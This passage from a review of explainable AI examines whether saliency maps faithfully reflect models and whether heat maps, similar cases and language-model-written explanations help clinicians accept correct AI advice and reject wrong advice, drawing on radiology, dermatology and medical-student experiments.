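All these methods describe what moved the output, or what would have moved it. In the SHAP example, the shares are 0.15 and 0.25 whether or not the defendant reoffends. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a paper on tuberculosis screening, shows heat maps for ten chest X-rays that the model called abnormal, five correctly and five wrongly. The heat maps for the wrong predictions also highlight regions, and Grad-CAM and a second method generally marked similar areas. So agreement between two heat maps is not a sign that the prediction is right.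 Similar cases are a partial exception, because their diagnoses come from outside the model and give the physician some new evidence.

### Does the explanation match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, treats faithfulness as independent of the model's accuracy, so an explanation of a bad prediction is still faithful if it correctly describes the bad reason behind it. Researchers can test faithfulness without involving physicians or judges.

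*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that became standard. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redraws the heat maps. This erases what the network learned, so the maps should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps throughout, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using the model.

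In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still produced a plausible map that highlighted most of a handwritten digit. A physician who judged such a map by eye could not have told that the network had learned no real relationship between the images and their labels.

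Later testing contradicted some of the verdicts on individual methods. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays, and both Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed. The criterion for passing may partly explain the difference. A method passed if randomising the model changed its maps at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. Five of the eight methods failed on images of collapsed lungs and two failed on images of pneumonia. XRAI, the method that located disease best, failed on both.

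The choice of images matters too, because a good saliency map and a bad one may both highlight the only object in a photograph. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests as well.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a deeper flaw in the randomisation test, which gives higher scores to maps that change more. Random noise changes the most, so a useless map can score very well. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, a faithful map should still ignore it after randomisation, but this lowers its score. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but beat several gradient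 methods on a test that hides parts of the image. Passing a sanity check is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, though failing one is still a reason for suspicion.

Tests that hide parts of the image also have problems. In a deletion test, researchers remove the most highlighted patches first and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this with breast MRI scans and found that the ranking of the explanation methods depended on how they removed the patches. When they painted patches black, the best method scored 0.346 and removal in random order scored 0.355, where lower is better. When they made the network skip the patches instead, the best methods scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512. Painted squares don't resemble anything in a real scan, so they probably disrupt the model's predictions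 wherever they are placed. Grad-CAM, the method clinicians are most likely to see, was among the two best under every procedure, which is modestly reassuring. However, most of the methods highlighted the tumour in malignant scans even though their faithfulness differed widely, so a map that looks right to a radiologist may still misrepresent the model.

### Does the heat map match the radiologist?

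Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings is easier to interpret clinically, but it tests the model and the explanation together. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. A second group of radiologists marked the same images to measure how well radiologists agree. Of seven heat-map methods, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines. Its hottest point fell inside the outlines 29% less often than the second group's chosen point, and 66% less often for lung lesions. The comparison used only images on which the model had detected the finding, so missed diagnoses do not explain the gap.

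Accurate predictions did not guarantee accurate maps. The model recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well (AUC 0.969), but the map's hottest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident, and did worst on small findings with complicated shapes, where a radiologist could most use help. However, its maps overlapped the outlines of collapsed or fluid-filled lung tissue better than the second group's markings did.

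Arun and colleagues averaged the outlines of all the collapsed lungs in their training and validation images into one template and laid it over every new X-ray. Although the template was the same for every patient, it located the disease at least as well as seven of the eight explanation methods they tested. A network trained specifically to outline collapsed lungs did far better than any of the eight, which suggests that hospitals wanting to know where the disease is should buy a model built for that purpose.

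Other results range from very poor to very good. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional network for 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the hottest point on the map fell on the tumour in 91% of cases. A hospital therefore cannot tell how good its own model's maps will be just from knowing that they were made with Grad-CAM.

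Heat maps may also work less well for some patients than others. Jaheen studied 1,345 mammogram views with cancer and found that Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. About half of this gap came from differences in the cases, mainly that cancers in dense breasts more often appeared as calcium specks. Jaheen also compared how far the models' scores fell when the cancer was digitally covered and when other parts of the breast were. The models relied less on the cancer in dense breasts. So some maps that missed the cancer may have correctly shown that the model was relying on other parts of the image, which a radiologist would want to know.

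### Explanations as a way to check the answer

People may not read even a faithful explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice about effort. A person can accept the model's answer without effort, or work to solve the problem or check the answer. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, the explanation does not change this choice. It should reduce over-reliance when the problem is hard and the explanation makes checking easy, and also when a mistake would have worse consequences for the person.

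They tested this with mazes. In the first experiment, 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Seeing the path made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, but in the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

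Further experiments varied the effort and the reward. Written directions ("left, up, right") took longer to follow than a drawn path, and people given them over-relied about as much as people given no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. In another experiment, paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer reduced over-reliance.

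These results show that over-reliance is not inevitable. They are weaker evidence about hospitals, because Vasconcelos and colleagues designed every wrong answer to come with a visible error, such as a path that crosses a wall. A heat map over a false alarm shows no such error. Clinicians also have far more at stake than 50 cents, which on this theory should make them check more, but they have less time.

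Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps a person and a model together outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. A path through a maze allows this, as does a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that states where Einstein was born. Highlighting part of a film review does not, because a reviewer may praise the special effects and still hate the film. If they are right, the format of an explanation should matter less than the task. This fits a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, in which the type of explanation made no significant difference to people's performance.

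Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people using the model did better than either people or the model alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern fits their theory, but it is a weak test because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public.

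Showing how a model reached its answer seldom exposes its errors, for two reasons. The model may be wrong for a believable reason, or it may be right for a strange one, in which case the explanation may lead people to reject a good answer. Forecasts of reoffending are also hard to check because no list of inputs can verify something that has not happened yet. In other cases, an explanation can give grounds for doubting an answer but cannot confirm it. If a heat map for lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the result, but a highlight inside the lung does not confirm cancer.

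Medical images probably fall between the maze and the film review. A heat map can lead a radiologist to an overlooked nodule, which they can then judge for themselves. It doesn't help when the highlighted tissue looks normal to a person, or when the model has missed the nodule and there is nothing to highlight.

Fok and Weld also conclude that an explanation's faithfulness to the model is largely irrelevant to a single decision, because even a made-up reason is useful if it leads the reader to conclusive evidence. This seems right for a radiologist with one scan, and it makes the technical tests above less important for that purpose. The conclusion is wrong for a defendant who wants to challenge a score and needs the real reason for it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn, over many cases, how a model tends to behave.

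### Validate the model, or replace it

The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations are the wrong remedy for opacity in medicine. A heat map shows which region mattered to a prediction but not what about it mattered, so people tend to assume that the model relied on what they would have noticed there. The physician then has to assess both a prediction and an explanation, each of unknown reliability. Ghassemi and her colleagues wanted hospitals to test models thoroughly on patients like their own instead. Doctors already prescribe many drugs whose mechanism is obscure because trials showed that they work. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which Ghassemi co-wrote, calls for experts to verify models' outputs through systematic protocols and would keep explanation tools for jobs such as debugging.

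Validation does not fully answer the physician's question either. If a trial shows that a model is right 90% of the time, the physician still does not know whether today's patient is in the other 10%. Results can also stop holding when a hospital changes its scanners or its mix of patients. Supporters hope that explanations will fill this gap. Ghassemi would reply that nobody has shown that they do, which is a question for experiments. In criminal justice, validation is harder because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released.

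Cynthia Rudin, who also co-wrote the critique of secrecy in COMPAS, objected in 2019 to any use of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Her argument is that if a simple explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, courts could use the explanation instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some people, and nobody can easily tell which. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can read directly, such as short points tables, and maintains that with well-organised data they are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.

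The case for using readable models instead of explaining opaque ones is persuasive for risk assessment, because simple formulas closely match COMPAS. The logical argument against explanations is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can omit details and still correctly identify the main reason for a prediction. For medical images, a readable model as accurate as a deep network may not exist. Prototype models are an attempt to build one, but they rely on similarity scores that are still hard to interpret.

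A readable model also does not guarantee better decisions. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people's performance did not differ significantly between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. However, a points table lets the judge or the defendant notice a wrong input, such as another person's conviction.

### What experiments should find

These positions lead to different expectations about how people who see an explanation will differ from people who see only the model's prediction. Suppose that when the model contradicts their own view, clinicians without explanations accept 60% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. These figures and those for the possible results are invented.

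| Effect of the explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises reliance selectively | 75% | 25% | The explanation makes errors cheap to spot |
| Raises reliance regardless of correctness | 75% | 55% | The explanation looks convincing whether or not the prediction is right |
| Leaves reliance unchanged | 60% | 40% | People ignore the explanation, or checking it takes as much work as deciding alone |

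An odd-looking explanation could also make people less likely to follow the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. The usual case for explanations is supported only if people follow correct predictions more often and incorrect ones less often. With an accurate model, though, an explanation that makes people follow both kinds more often can also raise the final score.

The theories also differ about where the selective pattern should appear. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, the same heat map should reduce over-reliance on the model when scans are difficult and do little when they are easy. If Fok and Weld are right, difficulty is not enough, and the heat map should help only where the radiologist can check the model's prediction by looking at the highlighted spot. Neither theory gives much reason to expect that a list of risk factors will help a judge recognise which forecasts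 of reoffending are wrong.

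## Experiments with clinicians: heat maps, similar cases and marked features

A wrong prediction can mislead experienced clinicians even without an explanation. In an experiment published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

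These figures do not include unaided readings of the same images, so they cannot show exactly how many errors the suggestions caused. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of such harm comes from single studies or limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Still, a few unusually hard images probably do not explain a fall of 37 points among experts. An explanation that exposed wrong suggestions could prevent many errors.

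### Heat maps over a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, using descriptions of real cases with chest X-rays. A model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

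Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without a model. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the same model with heat maps raised it by 4.4. The heat maps added about 1.5 points.

The researchers also trained some models to rely on a misleading clue, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Predictions from these biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to about 62%. Showing clinicians heat maps as well raised their accuracy by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

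This was close to the easiest test of whether heat maps help clinicians catch a model's errors. The maps correctly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, and some of the highlighted areas were outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour thinks clinicians must understand what a heat map shows before they can use it to catch an error. If so, a faithful explanation is not enough. That complicates guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

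The participants were mostly generalists, and radiologists might have noticed the misplaced highlights more often. The 11.3-point loss is also not an estimate of the likely harm in a hospital. A model that went wrong only with very old patients would do less harm on average, but all of that harm would be to those patients.

### Marked regions and similar cases

Different kinds of explanation can have different effects. In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI tool called ChestAId. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, and others saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Radiologists had prepared the advice and both kinds of explanation without using AI.

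Physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time when the advice was right, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical examples. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate harm.

The boxes also led physicians to spend less time considering the advice and to move towards it more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. The result suggests that the boxes worked mainly by making advice easier to accept. The physicians did not seem to notice, since the type of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt.

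The boxes helped most with findings that are easy to overlook. With correct advice, 64% of physicians who saw a box identified a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. For one collapsed lung, the figure was 97% in both groups. The boxes probably helped because they show physicians where to look, so that they can see the fracture directly, while a typical example only shows what rib fractures look like.

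Every physician in the ChestAId experiment saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either type is better than none. Nicolson and colleagues did compare an explanation with none in their study of fetal age, but with only ten clinicians. The clinicians estimated age from 65 ultrasound images alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation used images and heat maps to show which parts of earlier scans the new scan resembled.

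The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation, though this further improvement was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it every time. Its estimates closed about 55% of the gap between the clinicians and the model, and the explanations closed another 10%. With explanations, clinicians relied on the model too little more than twice as often as they relied on it too much.

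Individual clinicians reacted very differently, which the averages don't show. One agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with every estimate in both stages. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve, which suggests that a hospital could learn something by asking staff after a trial period. This finding is tentative because the study included only ten people.

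The explanations did not increase trust either. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, but the change was not statistically significant. Some clinicians found the explanations confusing or noticed that the model treated age differently than they would. Clinicians' comfort with using such a model in their own practice also fell, from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 by the end of the study.

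The clinicians were not trained to estimate fetal age by eye, which may have made them more willing to defer to the model than in their normal work. They always saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the small improvement.

A larger study of breast cancer has the same problem. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 28 clinicians diagnose sets of ten images under five conditions. The clinicians first worked without help, then saw the diagnosis of a model that was 81% accurate. Later sets added the probability of each diagnosis, then the tumour's estimated location, and finally areas of high and low confidence around it. More explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. However, everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice could have made the later explanations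 look better than they were, or fatigue could have made them look worse. The study is therefore weak evidence about which type of explanation works best.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to show clinicians what the model found in the marked area, which a heat map leaves out. Their model checked for features that dermatologists already use, such as thick branching lines or black dots at the edge of a mole, and predicted melanoma if it found at least two. Clinicians saw the names of the features and outlines of where they were. The diagnosis was therefore actually based on the listed features, although a neural network still determined whether each one was present.

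In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with its explanation too. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis and to 73.2% with the explanation. The second increase could easily have been due to chance. Explanations improved the results of 52 clinicians and worsened those of 34.

Clinicians' diagnoses were barely more accurate with explanations, but their trust in the model's decisions was 17.5% higher and their confidence in their own diagnoses was 12.3% higher.

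The trust does not seem to have been well calibrated either. Clinicians gave the model an average trust score of 6.96 when its prediction was shown as uncertain and 6.95 when it was shown as confident. Trust depended far more on whether the model agreed with them, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.80 when it did not. Among cases where they agreed, trust was slightly higher when the model listed the same features that the clinician had picked out earlier. However, a model that relies on the same features as a clinician may also make the same mistakes.

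Explanations raised clinicians' agreement with the model from 77.1% to 79.5%. On cases that the model got wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 11 points. The results show no sign that explanations helped clinicians reject the model's errors, and give some reason to suspect that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept those errors.

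A follow-up had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested 76 dermatologists and found that their accuracy rose from 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone to 82.7% when explanations were added. The increase was statistically significant but small, equal to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist across the 16 images each one saw. Explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists, worsened those of 20 and made no difference to the other 22.

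The researchers suggest that the follow-up succeeded because its explanations were simpler. The dermatologists saw only the feature that the model was most confident about, whereas the earlier experiment also showed doubtful ones. The model was also more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after every image. Any of these changes might have helped. Seeing the images again might also have helped, since the dermatologists diagnosed the same images twice and always saw the explanations the second time.

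The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. Without explanations, the dermatologists' gaze stopped an average of 14.2 times per image when they agreed with the model and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. So dermatologists looked harder when the model contradicted them, as appropriate reliance requires, whether or not they saw explanations. But we cannot tell from where they looked whether they were checking the model's answer or defending their own.

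### Written reasons and the accuracy at which they pay off

An experiment with medical students provides the clearest measurements of benefit and harm. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 students 15 written cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided the points again. A random half of the students also saw the model's reasons, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count. These explanations were short clinical arguments written by a language model, so the results may not apply to heat maps or lists of feature attributions.

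According to the paper's summary, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Accuracy here means the share of points that students gave to the correct diagnosis. Explanations pay off if the model is right often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses:

break-even accuracy = loss when wrong / (gain when right + loss when wrong) = 4.6 / (4.3 + 4.6) = 52%

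The figures in the paper's summary imply that explanations raise average accuracy when the model is right more than about 52% of the time. The model in the experiment was right 73.4% of the time, which implies an average gain of 1.9 points. The paper's detailed results instead give a gain of 6.3 points when the model is right and a loss of 4.9 when it is wrong, which would put the break-even point at 44% and the average gain at 3.3 points. The paper's own estimate of the overall gain is 3.2 points, which is closer to the 3.3 points than to the 1.9.

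The explanations did not help by making students more discerning. Their effects on the average points given to the correct diagnosis were largest when the student and the model disagreed.

| Student's first diagnosis | Model's advice | Before advice | After advice alone | After advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
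| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who started with the right diagnosis gave it about 80 points on average. Wrong advice alone cut this to 36, and adding reasons cut it to 21. But the reasons also helped students who had started with the wrong diagnosis to correct it. Explanations would have both effects if they looked equally convincing whether or not the prediction was right.

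Some students saw the model's probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single answer. When the model was wrong, these students gave 18.2% of their points to the correct diagnosis, compared with 10.4% for the others. Adding reasons to the probabilities reduced the share to 11.6%. A fluent argument may have made an uncertain suggestion seem more certain than it was.

Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the model is confident. This could work if the model's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. If the model is often confidently wrong, clinicians would see explanations in the cases where they do the most harm.

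The break-even point depends on how often students are right to begin with and how readily they follow the model, and both might differ among senior physicians. It also assumes that all errors are equally serious. A hospital that considers a newly introduced mistake twice as bad as a missed correction would need a model that is right about 68% of the time based on the summary's figures, or 61% based on the detailed ones.

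### Predictions from patient records

Treatment decisions often depend on a patient's records rather than an image, and Nicolson and colleagues cite two experiments on such decisions. In one, by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' choices of antidepressant worse. In the other, set in intensive care, Myura Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced what they prescribed.

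The antidepressant result fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. A list of symptoms that supposedly favour one antidepressant does little to help the physician verify the recommendation, because the patient may have those symptoms even if the drug is a poor choice.

The intensive-care result need not conflict with the fetal-age study, where clinicians who found the explanations helpful did improve, because the two studies compared helpfulness with different things. Nagendran looked at how far explanations changed decisions, and Nicolson at whether estimates became more accurate. An explanation can change a prescription without improving it, and a clinician can find one helpful because it confirms a decision they had already made.

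### When clinicians reject good advice

In several experiments, clinicians ignored correct AI advice more often than they trusted the AI too much, although much of the discussion of medical AI concerns excessive trust.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, combined simulations from six diagnostic settings, involving more than 300 medical professionals. Participants included radiologists reading knee scans, orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures, and clinicians assessing videos of the bowel. Each recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed, participants kept their original diagnosis 72% of the time, and the radiologists reading knee scans did so 87% of the time.

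Some of those original diagnoses were right, so right and wrong answers need to be considered separately. When clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept about five correct diagnoses for each one they gave up. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept about two errors for each one they corrected. These ratios point clearly to under-reliance on the AI as the bigger problem. The specialists reading spinal X-rays were the exception, as they corrected most of their errors when the AI was right.

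The advice still improved average accuracy, by 2 points according to the paper's summary and 3.5 according to its results. In two of the settings, clinicians improved even though the AI was less accurate than they were on average. They must have accepted enough of its good advice and rejected enough of its bad advice to benefit overall.

Cabitza and colleagues also report an appropriate reliance score of only 28%, but their formula makes reliance look worse than it was. When a clinician and the AI are both right initially, the formula counts the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident. A clinician who was already certain, and correct, about every patient would score zero with a perfect AI. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, describe the score as well below chance, but guessing would not produce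 50% on this formula. The separate counts of corrected and uncorrected errors are better evidence.

Unlike the preceding analysis, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) compared advice with and without explanations. In the study, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They saw each case in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and marks on the scan. The order was random, which controls for the practice effects that weaken the melanoma and fetal-age studies.

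Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than accepting wrong advice, and was associated with high uncertainty. The marks reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This is some of the best evidence in favour of explanations for medical images, though it supports a particular kind, one that points to something a physician can then see. The marks did not save reading time, and Gaube and colleagues conclude that hospitals will also need other measures against under-reliance.

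In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues argue that radiologists gain less from AI than they could because they make two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they fail to allow for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist suspects cancer because of a shadow and the model predicts cancer from the same shadow, the prediction adds little new evidence, but the radiologist may treat it as an independent second opinion.

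Underweighting the AI makes radiologists too slow to change their minds when it disagrees with them, and ignoring the overlap can make them too confident when it agrees. An explanation might help with the overlap by showing that the model relied on the same shadow. Underweighting is harder to fix with an explanation, because one that only makes the AI more persuasive would do so even when the AI is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to have either a radiologist or the AI assess a case alone than to have a radiologist assess it with the AI's help.

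### Why the results differ

Artificial errors cannot fully explain the conflicting results. Participants mostly under-relied on Cabitza's simulated AI, while the genuine errors of ChatGPT-4o badly misled the medical students. But artificial errors do limit what an experiment can show. Neither Dratsch's wrong suggestions nor ChestAId's were the real mistakes of a working model, and ChestAId's came with boxes as neat as those for its correct advice. Such experiments can show how persuasive an explanation is, but not whether a real model's explanations look odd when it is wrong.

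Model accuracy does not explain the split either. ChestAId was right in 75% of cases, the students' model in 73%, and most of Cabitza's simulated systems in about 80%. Accuracy does determine how often each kind of failure can occur. When a model is nearly always right, a clinician has few chances to over-rely on it and many to under-rely. Experiments that include many errors will therefore make over-reliance look more common than it would be with a better model. They may also change behaviour, since clinicians who notice several errors in an hour may become more suspicious than colleagues who see one a month.

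The difficulty of the cases explains part of the benefit. Marks and boxes helped most with hard head scans and easily missed fractures, where clinicians had the most to gain from being shown where to look. The gains came mainly from clinicians accepting more correct advice. These experiments do not show that explanations reduce over-reliance in hard cases, which the maze experiments would suggest.

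Expertise most plausibly explains why some clinicians over-rely and others under-rely. Bjelogrlic and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that novices tend to over-rely because they are worse at detecting errors, whereas experts may under-rely. The students and Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists fit the pattern for novices, and Cabitza's radiologists fit the pattern for experts. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists fit less well, since wrong suggestions misled them too.

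Cabitza's participants also had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. But the students also committed first, and still gave up correct diagnoses. Committing first probably helps people keep a correct diagnosis only if they know enough to defend it. None of these experiments varied both expertise and the order of events, so they cannot separate their effects.

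Expertise does not consistently predict who will benefit from an explanation. In the first melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, but the follow-up found no such relationship. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier X-ray experiment by Gaube that found a benefit for non-specialists but no significant benefit for specialists. In the ChestAId experiment, boxes around correct findings helped non-radiologists only when the tool reported high confidence, and radiologists only when it reported low confidence. Hospitals therefore have little evidence for giving explanations only to junior staff or only to senior staff.

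## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Explanations written by language models give reasons in fluent sentences and usually support one answer, whereas a heat map only marks an area and leaves readers to work out why it matters. Khanna and colleagues found that medical students who read such explanations accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people reject wrong advice.

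Some diagnostic models write their own explanations by reasoning step by step before they answer. In other systems, a second model writes the explanation afterwards to justify the first model's diagnosis. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) distinguishes the two but draws a parallel between them. Almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

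### The dermatology experiments

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two online experiments from 2024. In the first, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided which showed a harmless mole and which showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In the second, 153 primary care physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases.

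The researchers trained image models to advise the participants. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly 10 of the 12 cases each lay person saw, and on an average of 9.5 of the 12 each physician saw. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed only the predicted diagnosis and a confidence score. The other three explained the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation. Some participants answered before they saw the advice, and the others saw it from the start.

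GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, wrote the explanations but did not make the diagnoses. Its prompt included the image model's diagnosis and an instruction to explain the reason for it, so it wrote justifications for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. Its explanations for lay readers had to follow the ABCDE rule, a checklist of melanoma warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and the participants had just learned this rule in a tutorial.

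### What lay people did with the advice

Lay people classified 69.7% of the photographs correctly on their own and 75.8% with the model's help. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
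| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain and the largest loss. The overall gain was still positive because each person saw ten right predictions and only two wrong ones:

written explanation: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7

prediction only: (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) / 12 = 4.7

The second result differs from the reported 4.8 only because of rounding. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same gain and loss for written explanations, rounded to 13% and 21%.

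Heat maps had little effect whether the advice was right or wrong, just as they did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour's study from biased models. Written explanations widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points compared with the prediction alone. This increase was statistically significant, but neither the extra gain from right advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was significant by itself.

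The quality of the written explanations, which three dermatologists rated for correctness and usefulness, did not seem to matter much. When the prediction was right, lay people gained about 11 points more from a poor written explanation than from a heat map. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

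GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited ambiguous ones. In one case the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis with "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader could see some asymmetry in the mole and feel that they had checked the diagnosis, when they had checked only the stated reason. They lacked the knowledge to judge whether that much asymmetry pointed to cancer. Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can verify the answer should therefore be applied only when people can verify the answer itself, because verifying a stated reason can mislead them.

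### When a written explanation wins on average

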